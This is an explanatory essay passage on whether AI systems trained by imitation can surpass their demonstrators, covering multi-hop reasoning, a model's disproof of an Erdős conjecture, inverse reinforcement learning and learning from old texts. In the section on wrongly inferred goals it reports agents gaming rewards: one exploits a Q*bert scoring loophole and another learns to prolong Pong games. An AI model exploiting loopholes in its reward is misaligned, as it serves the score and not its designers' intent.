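
In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their models could combine two facts in new ways if the second fact had already served as the second step of some training example. Otherwise the models failed, however long they were trained.

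They trace the failure to how a transformer passes its input up through a stack of layers. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into a word. When it answers a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate answer, such as Galadron Abyss, and the upper layers must then look up a fact about it, which training on single facts never taught them to do. If the model writes the intermediate answer down, that answer re-enters at the bottom of the stack like any other word.

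This may explain why Abreu and colleagues' model did better than chance. Their test questions joined facts from different experts, but individual experts' examples had probably already used many of those facts as second steps. If real language models behave similarly, they can combine a cryptographer's knowledge with a lawyer's best when lawyers have already used the relevant legal facts in their own arguments. Specialists' writing is full of such arguments, so real text may be better than lists of single facts for training models to combine knowledge.

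Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that running the text through the same layers twice largely solved the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used fewer two-step examples per fact, and their plain looped model answered at most 1.2% of the hardest questions, those whose intermediate answer had never been an intermediate answer in training. They then built a model that passes the intermediate answer to the second round as an ordinary word. Trained only on the final answers, it learned to answer almost all of these questions and kept the ability.

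When trained to predict every word, as ordinary language models are, the same design reached 78% accuracy on average and then declined. The imitation loss itself may therefore work against this skill. The evidence comes from six runs of one small design in an artificial language.

Scale helps models combine facts, but slowly when imitation is their only training. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps if they have a great deal of training data. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters were trained only to predict a trillion tokens of general text. None reliably beat guessing on a two-step question about three people's birth years, even with all the facts in the prompt.

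The leading commercial models do far better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, and Greenblatt chose facts that were unlikely to appear together in any document:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
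| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the last two models, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which let them do more computation without writing down any reasoning. Without the added numbers, Gemini scored 46% on two-step questions. Gemini's written reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly, and there is a small chance that the model still produced some hidden reasoning. A later post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, reports that OpenAI's newer model can handle roughly four or five steps, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure.

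These scores show that a language model can combine separately learned facts, but not that imitation alone is enough, because after the models learn to predict text, the companies train them further, including by reinforcement learning.

### A proof that joined two fields

The clearest case of a model using its breadth to do what no specialist had done is in mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than the grid. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements contain at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number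 above 0.

The construction extends a familiar idea from geometry with tools from algebraic number theory. The points of a square grid can be treated as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems that allow many more differences of length one. Number theorists already knew how to show that suitable systems exist, but few people working on the geometry problem knew that theory.

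In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians check and simplify the model's proof and add their own comments. Thomas Bloom argues that to find it, a person would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory. Few people met all four conditions. Daniel Litt suggests that specialization may have kept mathematicians from finding some good results of this kind. Timothy Gowers credits the model's "encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics" and its ability to spend time on unlikely ideas.

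Lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems. He thought of the kind of sequence the model later used, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail, and he made no progress. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. On her account, nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

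A second system later arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro working on the problem together over 15 rounds, without internet access but with a shared record of partial results and failed attempts. Their result makes it less likely that the first success depended on something specific to OpenAI's model.

Neither case tests pure imitation. In its announcement, OpenAI describes its model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, but doesn't explain how it did train the model. Balesni and colleagues note that OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning on outcomes to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning in 2024, so the newer model very probably had such training too.

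Arul Shankar, who read the model's lengthy written reasoning, reports that the model quickly tried a vast array of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the one that succeeded. The model could have learned the separate ideas from human text, since most of them were already in the literature. Its persistence and its ability to tell which idea was worth pursuing may come more from reinforcement learning.

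## Inferring what the demonstrators were trying to do

Someone who watches a driver brake late and roll over the stop line can tell that the driver meant to stop before it. A system that inferred this aim could stop in the right place even if no driver in its data ever did. Voting and skill selection can't do this because they need at least some demonstrators to take the right action.

Researchers call this approach inverse reinforcement learning because it starts from behaviour and looks for a score that would explain that behaviour. The learner can then practise, usually in a simulator, until it scores higher than the demonstrators did.

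Many goals fit the same behaviour, which makes the demonstrators' goal hard to infer. A chess player who loses the queen may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be skilfully trying to lose. A goal that scores every outcome zero also fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that demonstrations alone do not determine the goal, so every method has to add an assumption or further information.

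### Apprenticeship learning

An early method comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that they could drive competently but could not write down how a driver should trade off speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane. They assumed that the score is a weighted sum of k known features, with unknown weights:

Score(π) = w₁ × μ₁(π) + … + wₖ × μₖ(π)

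Here μᵢ(π) is the average total of feature i over a run with policy π, with later moments counting slightly less. A policy with the same feature totals as the expert has the same score whatever the weights are, so the learner does not need to find the true weights.

The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until no weights give the expert a noticeable lead. Some mixture of the collected policies then nearly matches the expert's feature totals.

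To test the algorithm, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles in a simulator. The algorithm reproduced all of them, including a "nasty" style in which the researcher tried to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the researcher was in collision about 12% of the time and the algorithm's copy about 13%.

### The guarantee of Syed and Schapire

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that matching the totals makes the learner almost as good as the expert but "also almost as badly" behaved when the expert is poor. They removed the upper limit by assuming that the learner knows which direction of each feature is good. If more of every feature is better, the weights are never negative, and they can be scaled to add up to 1. The learner then picks the policy with the largest lead over the expert under the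 least favourable weights:

v = max over π of [ min over w of Σ wᵢ × (μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(expert)) ]

This is a game between a learner who chooses a policy and an opponent who chooses the weights. Its value, v, is never below zero, because the learner can always get a lead of zero, whatever the weights, by copying the expert exactly.

The published proof has one more step, because the algorithm only mixes policies that never act at random, and the expert may. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, v stays the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. There is always a best policy for those weights that never acts at random, so the learner can respond with it and score at least as high as the expert.

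Suppose the two features are speed and safety, and the policies have these totals:

| | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Policy A | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Policy B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If speed has weight w and safety 1 − w, policy A leads the expert by

0.2 × w + 0.05 × (1 − w) = 0.05 + 0.15 × w

Policy A's lead over the expert is smallest when only safety counts, at 0.05, so it beats the expert whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would not find this improvement because it is designed to match the expert's 0.6 and 0.7.

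Policy B is slower than the expert, so following it alone guarantees no gain. But a learner that follows A in two out of every three runs and B in the other has average totals of 0.7 and 0.8 on the two features. Both are 0.1 higher than the expert's, which doubles the guaranteed gain.

This depends on knowing whether more of each feature is good or bad. A learner that is unsure whether speed is desirable has to include both speed and its negative as features, and likewise for safety. The opponent can then put all the weight on going slowly, and policy A loses by 0.2. Only an exact match with the expert avoids a loss under every choice of weights, so v is zero and the learner is again limited to copying the expert.

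Syed and Schapire's driving experiments support this. One expert drove fast and hit 1.1 cars per second, while the learned policy drove just as fast and hit 0.5. Another expert drove slowly, aimed at other cars and kept leaving the road, but the policy learned from this driver went at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. When Syed and Schapire ran the algorithm with no expert at all, they got the same behavior. The learner seems to have gained very little from the bad driver's demonstrations, and its improvement came from what the researchers had told it about the features.

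### Rankings in place of known features

In 2019, two papers replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network that learns the goal from rankings. The method in Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, is called T-REX. It receives demonstrations ordered from worst to best, and its network assigns a reward to every situation. Let Rᵢ and Rⱼ be the total rewards of two demonstrations, where j ranks above i. The loss for this pair is

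Loss = −log( e^Rⱼ ÷ (e^Rᵢ + e^Rⱼ) )

If the network gives the better demonstration a total of 3 and the worse one 2, it assigns the correct order a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training on many pairs pushes the totals into the right order, and an agent then uses reinforcement learning to maximize the inferred reward. A ranking rules out a reward function that gives everything zero. It also shows what separates better attempts from worse ones, and the agent can go further in the same direction than the best demonstration did.

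Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to supply the ranking. Their method, D-REX, first trains an ordinary imitator, then runs it with some of its actions replaced by random ones. In the video games, they replaced 2, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the actions, with 20 runs at each level. D-REX ranks runs with less noise higher. This assumes that the demonstrator was better than chance and that more noise makes the play worse, which was roughly true on average in their tests. D-REX then passes the ranked runs to T-REX.

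They also proved a condition under which the learned policy beats the demonstrators' average:

Score(best possible) − Score(demonstrators) > d + 2e ÷ (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error of the inferred reward in any situation, and d is the largest gap between the feature totals of the learned policy and those of the best possible policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, which is below 1. With γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and d = 1, the right side is 3, so the demonstrators must score more than 3 points below the best possible score. For scale, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

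The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing the true score. It still predicts the pattern seen in chess, where weaker players leave more room for improvement.

The two methods had different demonstrations of the same Atari video games:

| Game | Best demonstration (T-REX) | T-REX | Best demonstration (D-REX) | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
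| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven, and also in two simulated running tasks.

These results make the methods look somewhat better than they are. The demonstrators were programs that had been only partly trained and had a lot of room to improve, and both papers report the best of three training runs. T-REX's rankings also came from the true game score, so it learned from the score indirectly. When paid workers ranked the demonstrations instead, they ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When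 it learned from recordings of human novices, again ranked by true score, it beat the best human in three of five games.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

T-REX and D-REX are now mainly baselines for newer work. One 2025 method, the double exploration of Zhao and colleagues, rewards its agent without ranking anything. The agent earns reward for behaving so much like the expert that a second network can't distinguish them, and for novelty, which the method measures by how badly a model trained on the demonstrations predicts what happens next. A further bonus encourages the agent to spread out over many situations. The demonstrations were just 10% of the expert's play up to its first lost life.

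Over six Atari games, the average results depended on which rewards the agent received:

| Rewards | Score relative to the expert | Games in which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5.33 times | 6 |
| All except resemblance to the expert | 4.71 times | 5 |
| All except novelty | 0.64 times | 2 |
| Resemblance to the expert only | 0.37 times | 1 |

Most of the gain disappears when the novelty reward is removed, but remains without the imitation reward. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a task in which seeking novelty agrees with the true score, and that it succeeds partly for this reason. In many video games, a player who survives and reaches new screens also collects points. The improvement over earlier methods was smaller in simulated robot tasks, and one walking robot showed almost no improvement (998 points against 997). In a task such as keeping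 a pole still, rewarding novelty would presumably hurt performance.

The other 2025 method, by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, learns from recordings that show the situations an expert passed through but not the expert's actions. As the agent explores, if one of its moves produces nearly the same change as a step in the recording, it treats that move as the expert's. It follows the expert's move when it estimates that move to be better than its own, and otherwise relies more on its own experience. It scored up to 130% more than a standard reinforcement learning agent. However, it receives the true score throughout, so the result shows that demonstrations help reinforcement learning but not whether imitation alone can exceed the demonstrator.

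Two papers from 2026 address how to infer a goal from several imperfect demonstrators. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every goal that fits the evidence instead of picking one. Their method must be given an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible score. Each limit rules out some goals, and only those that satisfy all the limits remain.

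Suppose one courier scores 1 for speed and 0 for care, while another scores 0 for speed and 1 for care. A third way of working would score 0.7 on both. If the first courier's weighted score is at most 0.3 below the best possible, speed must have a weight of at least 0.4, because otherwise the third way would be more than 0.3 ahead. The same limit for the second courier means that speed has a weight of at most 0.6. For every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the third way is best, although neither courier demonstrated it.

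A ranking would be useless here, because the two couriers are equally good. Kim and colleagues also prove that methods in the style of T-REX can keep a fixed error on data that lets their own method get arbitrarily close to the right set of goals. Their method can fail, however, if the stated limits are wrong. For example, if someone declared that each courier fell at most 0.1 short, no weights would satisfy both limits.

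Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, try to infer who is skilled from the demonstrations. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in different proportions. They train a network to predict which demonstrator took each action. Suppose one person acts well 80% of the time and another 20%, and both supply equal amounts of data. An action that belongs only to the good behaviour then has an 80% chance of having come from the first person, while an action that belongs only to the bad behaviour has a 20% chance. The network's predictions therefore separate the actions into two groups, but an expert must answer at least one question to identify the good group.

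An agent trained on the resulting scores did about as well as methods that learned from the good actions alone, even when each demonstrator acted well only 5 to 15% of the time. The agent therefore did far better than any of the demonstrators. But the data already contained the good behaviour, so this is closer to removing the demonstrators' errors than to pursuing a goal beyond what any of them had shown.

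### Whether this still counts as imitation

The survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treats inverse reinforcement learning as a main branch of imitation learning, one concerned with why the expert acts as well as how. But an agent trained to outperform the expert is no longer being trained to match the expert's policy, and these methods copy actions only in their first stage, if at all. The second stage is reinforcement learning on an inferred score, much like Cunningham's case of searching for text that people would rate highest.

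So they don't refute the cap on copying. They do refute a broader claim that people often run together with it, that a system without access to the true score can't outperform the people or programs it learns from. How strongly each result counts against that claim depends on what the learner had besides demonstrations:

| Method | What it uses besides demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire | Which direction of each feature is good |
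| T-REX | A ranking, usually based on the true score |
| D-REX | The assumption that random actions make play worse |
| Double exploration | A reward for novelty |
| Imitation from observed situations | The true score |
| Kim and colleagues | A limit on each demonstrator's shortfall |
| Pan and colleagues | Who gave each demonstration, and at least one expert answer |

D-REX is the best counterexample because its assumption holds for almost any competent demonstrator. But its agent still needed millions of steps of practice in a simulator. Copying requires no practice, which is much of its appeal when trial and error is slow or dangerous.

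### When the inferred goal is wrong

An agent that pursues an inferred goal is not limited to what the demonstrators did, so an error in that goal can make it behave very differently from them. T-REX scored zero in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, according to Brown and colleagues, it learned a goal that rewarded long games without a clear winner. D-REX lost its Pong games by 9.5 points on average, while its demonstrators won theirs by 3.7 and an agent that simply copied them won by 8.6.

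Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it steers the agent towards situations with the highest inferred reward, including those where the reward is overestimated. The condition for beating the demonstrators reflects this because it depends on the largest error in any situation, including the many situations that appear in no demonstration.

Rules that every demonstrator obeys are especially easy to miss. If no driver in the data ever mounts the pavement, ranking the drives gives no information about pavements. An agent that learned only that faster drives rank higher might cut a corner by driving across the pavement. An ordinary imitator would probably stay on the road, because it has no examples of doing anything else. D-REX has some protection, because its noisy runs, which rank low, would sometimes mount the pavement.

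A high score can also hide the problem. In Q*bert, D-REX scored very well by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, but the demonstrators did not play that way.

Defenders of these methods can answer that copying fails too. An ordinary imitator in the T-REX experiments scored below the demonstrators' average in all eight games, and in Hero it scored 2,167, less than a third of that average. Brown and colleagues report that D-REX's worst runs were better than the worst runs of either the demonstrators or standard imitators. Pursuing a roughly correct goal can work better than copying behavior imperfectly, particularly in situations that the demonstrators never met.

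A better answer is to let the demonstrations go on limiting the agent while it improves. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, train an agent to beat demonstrations on every listed cost at once, without inferring how much each cost matters. For each cost, the agent's penalty is

max( 0, α × (agent's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1 )

where a larger α means that a smaller lead is enough to bring the penalty to zero. Suppose α is 10, and a person lands a simulated spacecraft 0.5 units off target with a spin of 0.3. An agent that lands 0.3 off target with a spin of 0.35 pays nothing for its position but 1.5 for its spin. Landing still closer to the target would not reduce that penalty. If both penalties are zero, the person should prefer the agent's landing however they weigh the two costs.

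In experiments, this produced landings and other behaviour that met the guarantee much more often than earlier methods did, and its true scores were competitive. The protection covers only the listed costs, so it would not keep a car off the pavement unless driving on the pavement was one of them.

Syed and Schapire describe a stricter limit for learners that don't know how the world responds to their actions. The learner treats any action that the expert rarely or never took in a given situation as leading to a "dead state". It can still combine the expert's usual actions in better ways, but it will avoid a better action that the expert never tried.

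## Whether imitation can yield skills that no demonstrator had

An imitator can outperform its demonstrators without being able to do anything new. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert could not. Abreu and colleagues' classification covers denoising, skill selection and skill generalization, but they concede that it leaves out skill discovery.

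Lowering the temperature cannot produce an action that no demonstrator ever takes. Combining known facts goes further, but each fact still comes from somebody.

In long tasks, though, reliability alone can produce results that nobody has reached. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps, and mathematicians choose the right one 60% of the time at each step. If they can't tell when they have gone wrong, they complete the proof with probability 0.6⁴⁰, about once in 750 million attempts. An imitator near temperature 0 takes the most common step every time and completes the proof on the first attempt. The proof would be new, although most mathematicians would have chosen each step in it. It is harder to say whether an imitator can acquire an ability that its demonstrators lacked even for a single step.

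### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that imitation is not limited to the demonstrators' skills, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, and one line reads "8633, 89, 97". The writer could have picked two primes and multiplied them. A model that processes the line from left to right gets 8633 first, and has to factor it to predict what comes next.

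In one example, a writer picks two of the 21 two-digit primes at random and writes their product, followed by the two primes. A model that cannot factor and gives each prime an equal chance has an average loss of log 21, or 3.04, on the first prime. A model that can factor only has to guess which of the two primes comes first, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours an ability that the writer never used. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models will not manage to factor products of large primes.

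Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists themselves may not have been able to predict. A poet can spend hours on a verse that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word. Even nonsense is easier to write than to predict, since the writer can put down anything.

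None of this contradicts the proof of the cap, because the proof compares the imitator with the demonstrators' records, not with everything the demonstrators could do. Every line in the list of factors is correct, so a perfect imitator only equals the list. But the people who wrote it might fail if asked to factor 8633. The list makes them look better at factoring than they are, because they knew the factors before they had the number to be factored.

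Missing information usually hurts an imitator, as Mammadov and colleagues found. It can make the imitator more capable than the demonstrator only if the imitator can work out the missing information from what it does see.

Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPT models train on is harder than being a human, and calls this a "naked mathematical truth". Several commenters on the essay agreed that prediction does not stop at human level but rejected the comparison. They argued that being human is not a task with a fixed standard, and that more intelligent people do better at it. They added that predicting text well enough to function as a typical person is easier than predicting it almost perfectly.

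Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading of the claim, that the prediction task, like chess, leaves room for improvement above human level. This reading is correct but weaker, because it describes what training favours and does not establish what any model learns.

### Human methods carried out better

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader case in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They argue that new insights come from ordinary mental operations, which a system could learn from people and then perform faster and with fewer mistakes. A student might also use a teacher's technique for something the teacher never tried.

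One of their examples is Deep Blue, the chess computer that played far better than the people who built it. It considered how a game might continue, as people do, but much more quickly and accurately. But its programmers wrote the search method, so Deep Blue shows that a machine can carry out a human method better than people can, not that it can learn the method by imitation. Their other example, AlphaGo, learned partly by playing against itself.

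There is better evidence that imitators can learn methods, not only answers. When Abreu and colleagues gave their model examples of step-by-step work, it used the same procedure to combine facts from different experts.

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the argument about prediction to science. In the late 1500s, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later used these records to discover that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe had never worked out. A model trained on text up to 1601 would have to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal, including during the periods when Mars seems to move backwards across the sky. Better predictions would lower its loss, so training would strengthen any part of the model that captured how planets move, whether or not Brahe understood it.

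The numbers Brahe wrote down depended on where the planets were, so an imitator of such records learns about the sky as well as about a person, and can in principle find any pattern the records contain. Language models can already do something similar on a small scale. In experiments, they have pieced together hints from many documents to infer facts that no training document stated.

### From the training target to the system's behaviour

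Even if an ability would lower the loss, training may not produce it. Suppose one token in a billion is a position of Mars, and a model could lower its loss on those tokens by 3. Its average loss would fall by only three billionths. A slight improvement in grammar would probably lower it more, so a model of limited size may never learn to predict the position of Mars.

A model can also predict well without finding the underlying law. Astronomers before Kepler predicted planets' positions with combinations of circles. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics. They argue only that an imitator can in principle surpass its teachers, and treat whether present methods are adequate as a separate question.

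If training does produce the ability, the model may still not use it, because its output is a prediction of what a person would write. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess which mistakes that person will make. She makes those mistakes while playing the part, though she may not be prone to them herself. Likewise, a model that had worked out the orbit of Mars would continue a bad astrologer's almanac with wrong positions, because those are the most likely next words.

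A system's behaviour can fall far short of its ability. The chess network Allie, which can be set to imitate players of a given rating, played like a weak player at a low setting but more than 1,000 rating points better at a high one.

A chess network can be trained to imitate players of a specified rating, but its training data don't determine how it would play at a superhuman rating such as 3500, because no player in the data had that rating. Similarly, a language model given the heading of a physics paper from the year 2200 might write better physics, but most existing text with such a date is science fiction.

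A better prompt would make the truth the most likely continuation, such as an empty entry in Brahe's journal. This works only where the training text is reliably correct, and a scientist who wants a new theory of matter has no such text for the model to continue.

### Whether a frozen model can keep learning

People acquire new skills over months of study and practice, during which their brains change. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once training ends. Sceptics that imitation can yield new skills argue that a model with fixed weights cannot copy a person who goes on learning, even if it closely copies what that person can do today.

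The sceptics give the example of a program that learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random moves and improving over a million rounds. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the program's moves from the complete record, and its developers then freeze its weights. The transformer might play as well as the program did at any point in the record. But the program would keep improving if it practised for another ten million moves, and the sceptics expect the transformer would not.

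An ideal imitator that could search every possible computer program would find the learning algorithm that produced the record and continue running it. But a transformer can only represent what its layers can compute. To continue the learning, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights without changing its own.

The sceptics' main thought experiment concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Developers would remove every trace of the subject from a language model's training text, then put a textbook in the trained model's prompt and ask questions that go beyond the book. The sceptics predict that the model would fail. Most sentences in the textbook explain one unfamiliar idea in terms of another, and the later chapters make no sense to a reader who has not absorbed the earlier ones. A student absorbs them over several weeks, but the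 model's weights do not change as it reads. As of March 2026, nobody had run the experiment.

#### Written notes and serial depth

Critics of this argument reply that the model can take notes. The number of layers in a transformer limits how many reasoning steps can build on one another, a limit called serial depth. But every token the model writes goes through all the layers again, so long notes allow many more steps. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation, and build the next idea on that.

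The sceptics answer that notes are just more text, like the textbook, which already contains good explanations. They argue that if the model cannot understand the textbook with its present weights, it will not understand its notes either. They expect it to fail even with the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped invent matrices.

This answer seems too strong, because a model's notes can suit it better than a textbook does. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that its own lower layers can use quickly, and to try another explanation when one fails. But notes can carry only limited information from the top layers back to the bottom, at most 17 bits per token with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

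#### Long contexts and other designs

A transformer also stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed and can use them when processing later tokens. Defenders of long contexts argue that these stored results affect the next token much as updated weights would. However, each layer can use only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. A longer text gives the model more stored results to use but doesn't add layers in which to build one idea on another.

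If serial depth is the real obstacle, the limit comes from transformers, not from imitation. A recurrent network carries memory forward between steps, so its chain of reasoning can grow with the length of the task. In one small demonstration, such a network imitated an algorithm for choosing among slot machines that pay out at different rates. The training records covered 50 rounds, but the network kept learning until round 100 with its weights frozen. However, the algorithm only has to track how often it has tried each machine and what it has won.

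Defenders also cite experiments in which transformers learn to imitate records of other programs learning. In one, the imitator improved much faster than its teacher over the first 31 rounds. But its training data probably included later rounds, in which the teacher played well, so it may just have copied good play. A better test would end the records while the teacher was still playing badly, then check whether the imitator played better than the teacher ever did in them.

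Some critics accept that frozen models learn little but deny that this matters much. A model already has the concepts of statistics and computer science, and many unsolved problems may need nothing more. Developers can also train the next model on the last one's results, which updates the weights, so the argument about frozen models no longer applies.

### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers can test for new skills by training a model only on old texts and checking whether it can make discoveries that people made later. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Telling a modern model to act as if it lived in 1911 is no substitute, because this does not reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

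Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested models of this kind on programming in Python, which appeared about sixty years later. Each model saw a few example programs in the prompt and had 100 attempts at each problem.

The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but improved slowly as training computation grew. All their correct programs were either simple one-liners, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

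Levine and colleagues suggest that the model understood something about inverse functions. That is possible, but a model that copies an example with small random changes might also find the right answer within 100 attempts.

This is the closest experiment so far to the one about linear algebra, and its results partly support both sides. Nobody who wrote before 1931 could program in Python, so writing even a one-line program is a skill that no demonstrator had. But the examples in the prompt supplied the language, and the model did very little with it. The sceptics would predict this, although they would have more trouble explaining the steady improvement if it continued in much larger models.

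Old text also handicaps these models for a reason unrelated to discovery. Most of it comes from scanned pages, which conventional software transcribes badly. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised the figure to 70%.

They also measured how well the model anticipated the future, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which tests several models with different cutoff dates, reports a similar rise around each cutoff. A model that predicts events well should show a smaller rise, but new names and words would raise the loss even if the model had predicted the events.

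Leaks from later text are a bigger problem, because they can look like discoveries. Old books may have modern introductions, and some documents are misdated. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War leaked into the 13-billion-parameter talkie. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, but a success would be weak evidence of invention unless they could rule out a leak.

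#### Discovering zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, avoided leaks by testing whether networks could make a much simpler discovery. They trained networks of up to 124 million parameters on 10,000 problems with the digits 1 to 9, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. The symbol 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10. They tested the networks on problems that involve zero as a number, such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

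The networks failed to discover zero, even those that had first learned to predict English text from which the researchers had removed mathematical symbols and nearly all numerals. The networks had no such trouble when the researchers held out another digit in the same way, so the difficulty was specific to zero.

Performance improved substantially once the researchers added tens or hundreds of problems involving zero to the training data. Networks that had learned English first needed about half as many of these examples, so language made the new concept easier to learn from demonstrations but did not remove the need for them.

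The experiment is evidence that imitation does not easily lead to discovery, though it tested only small networks that had to answer without written working. People were also slow to develop the idea of zero. Zeng and colleagues note that the Babylonians used a symbol for an empty place in a number, but more than two thousand years passed before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628.

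### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Most leading language models learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already had, a new skill in the finished system is evidence about what imitation can teach. But if reinforcement learning adds abilities, the skill may owe little to imitation.

Researchers often examine this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, as Levine and colleagues did with Python. They count the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

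1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the original model has a 5% chance on every problem. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest:

| Attempts per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is much more useful, but it solves no problems that the original could not, and it can no longer solve some that the original could. In this example, reinforcement learning had much the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature.

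Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models did better when both had many. They concluded that current reinforcement learning does not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning. A model could, however, learn new ones by imitating a stronger model.

The same year, Liu and colleagues objected that the training in such experiments was too short. After longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it made. Both findings can be right, because they concern different amounts of training.

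The test can mislead in both directions. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Counting only final answers therefore makes the original model look more capable than it is. Checking the reasoning as well would expose most lucky guesses.

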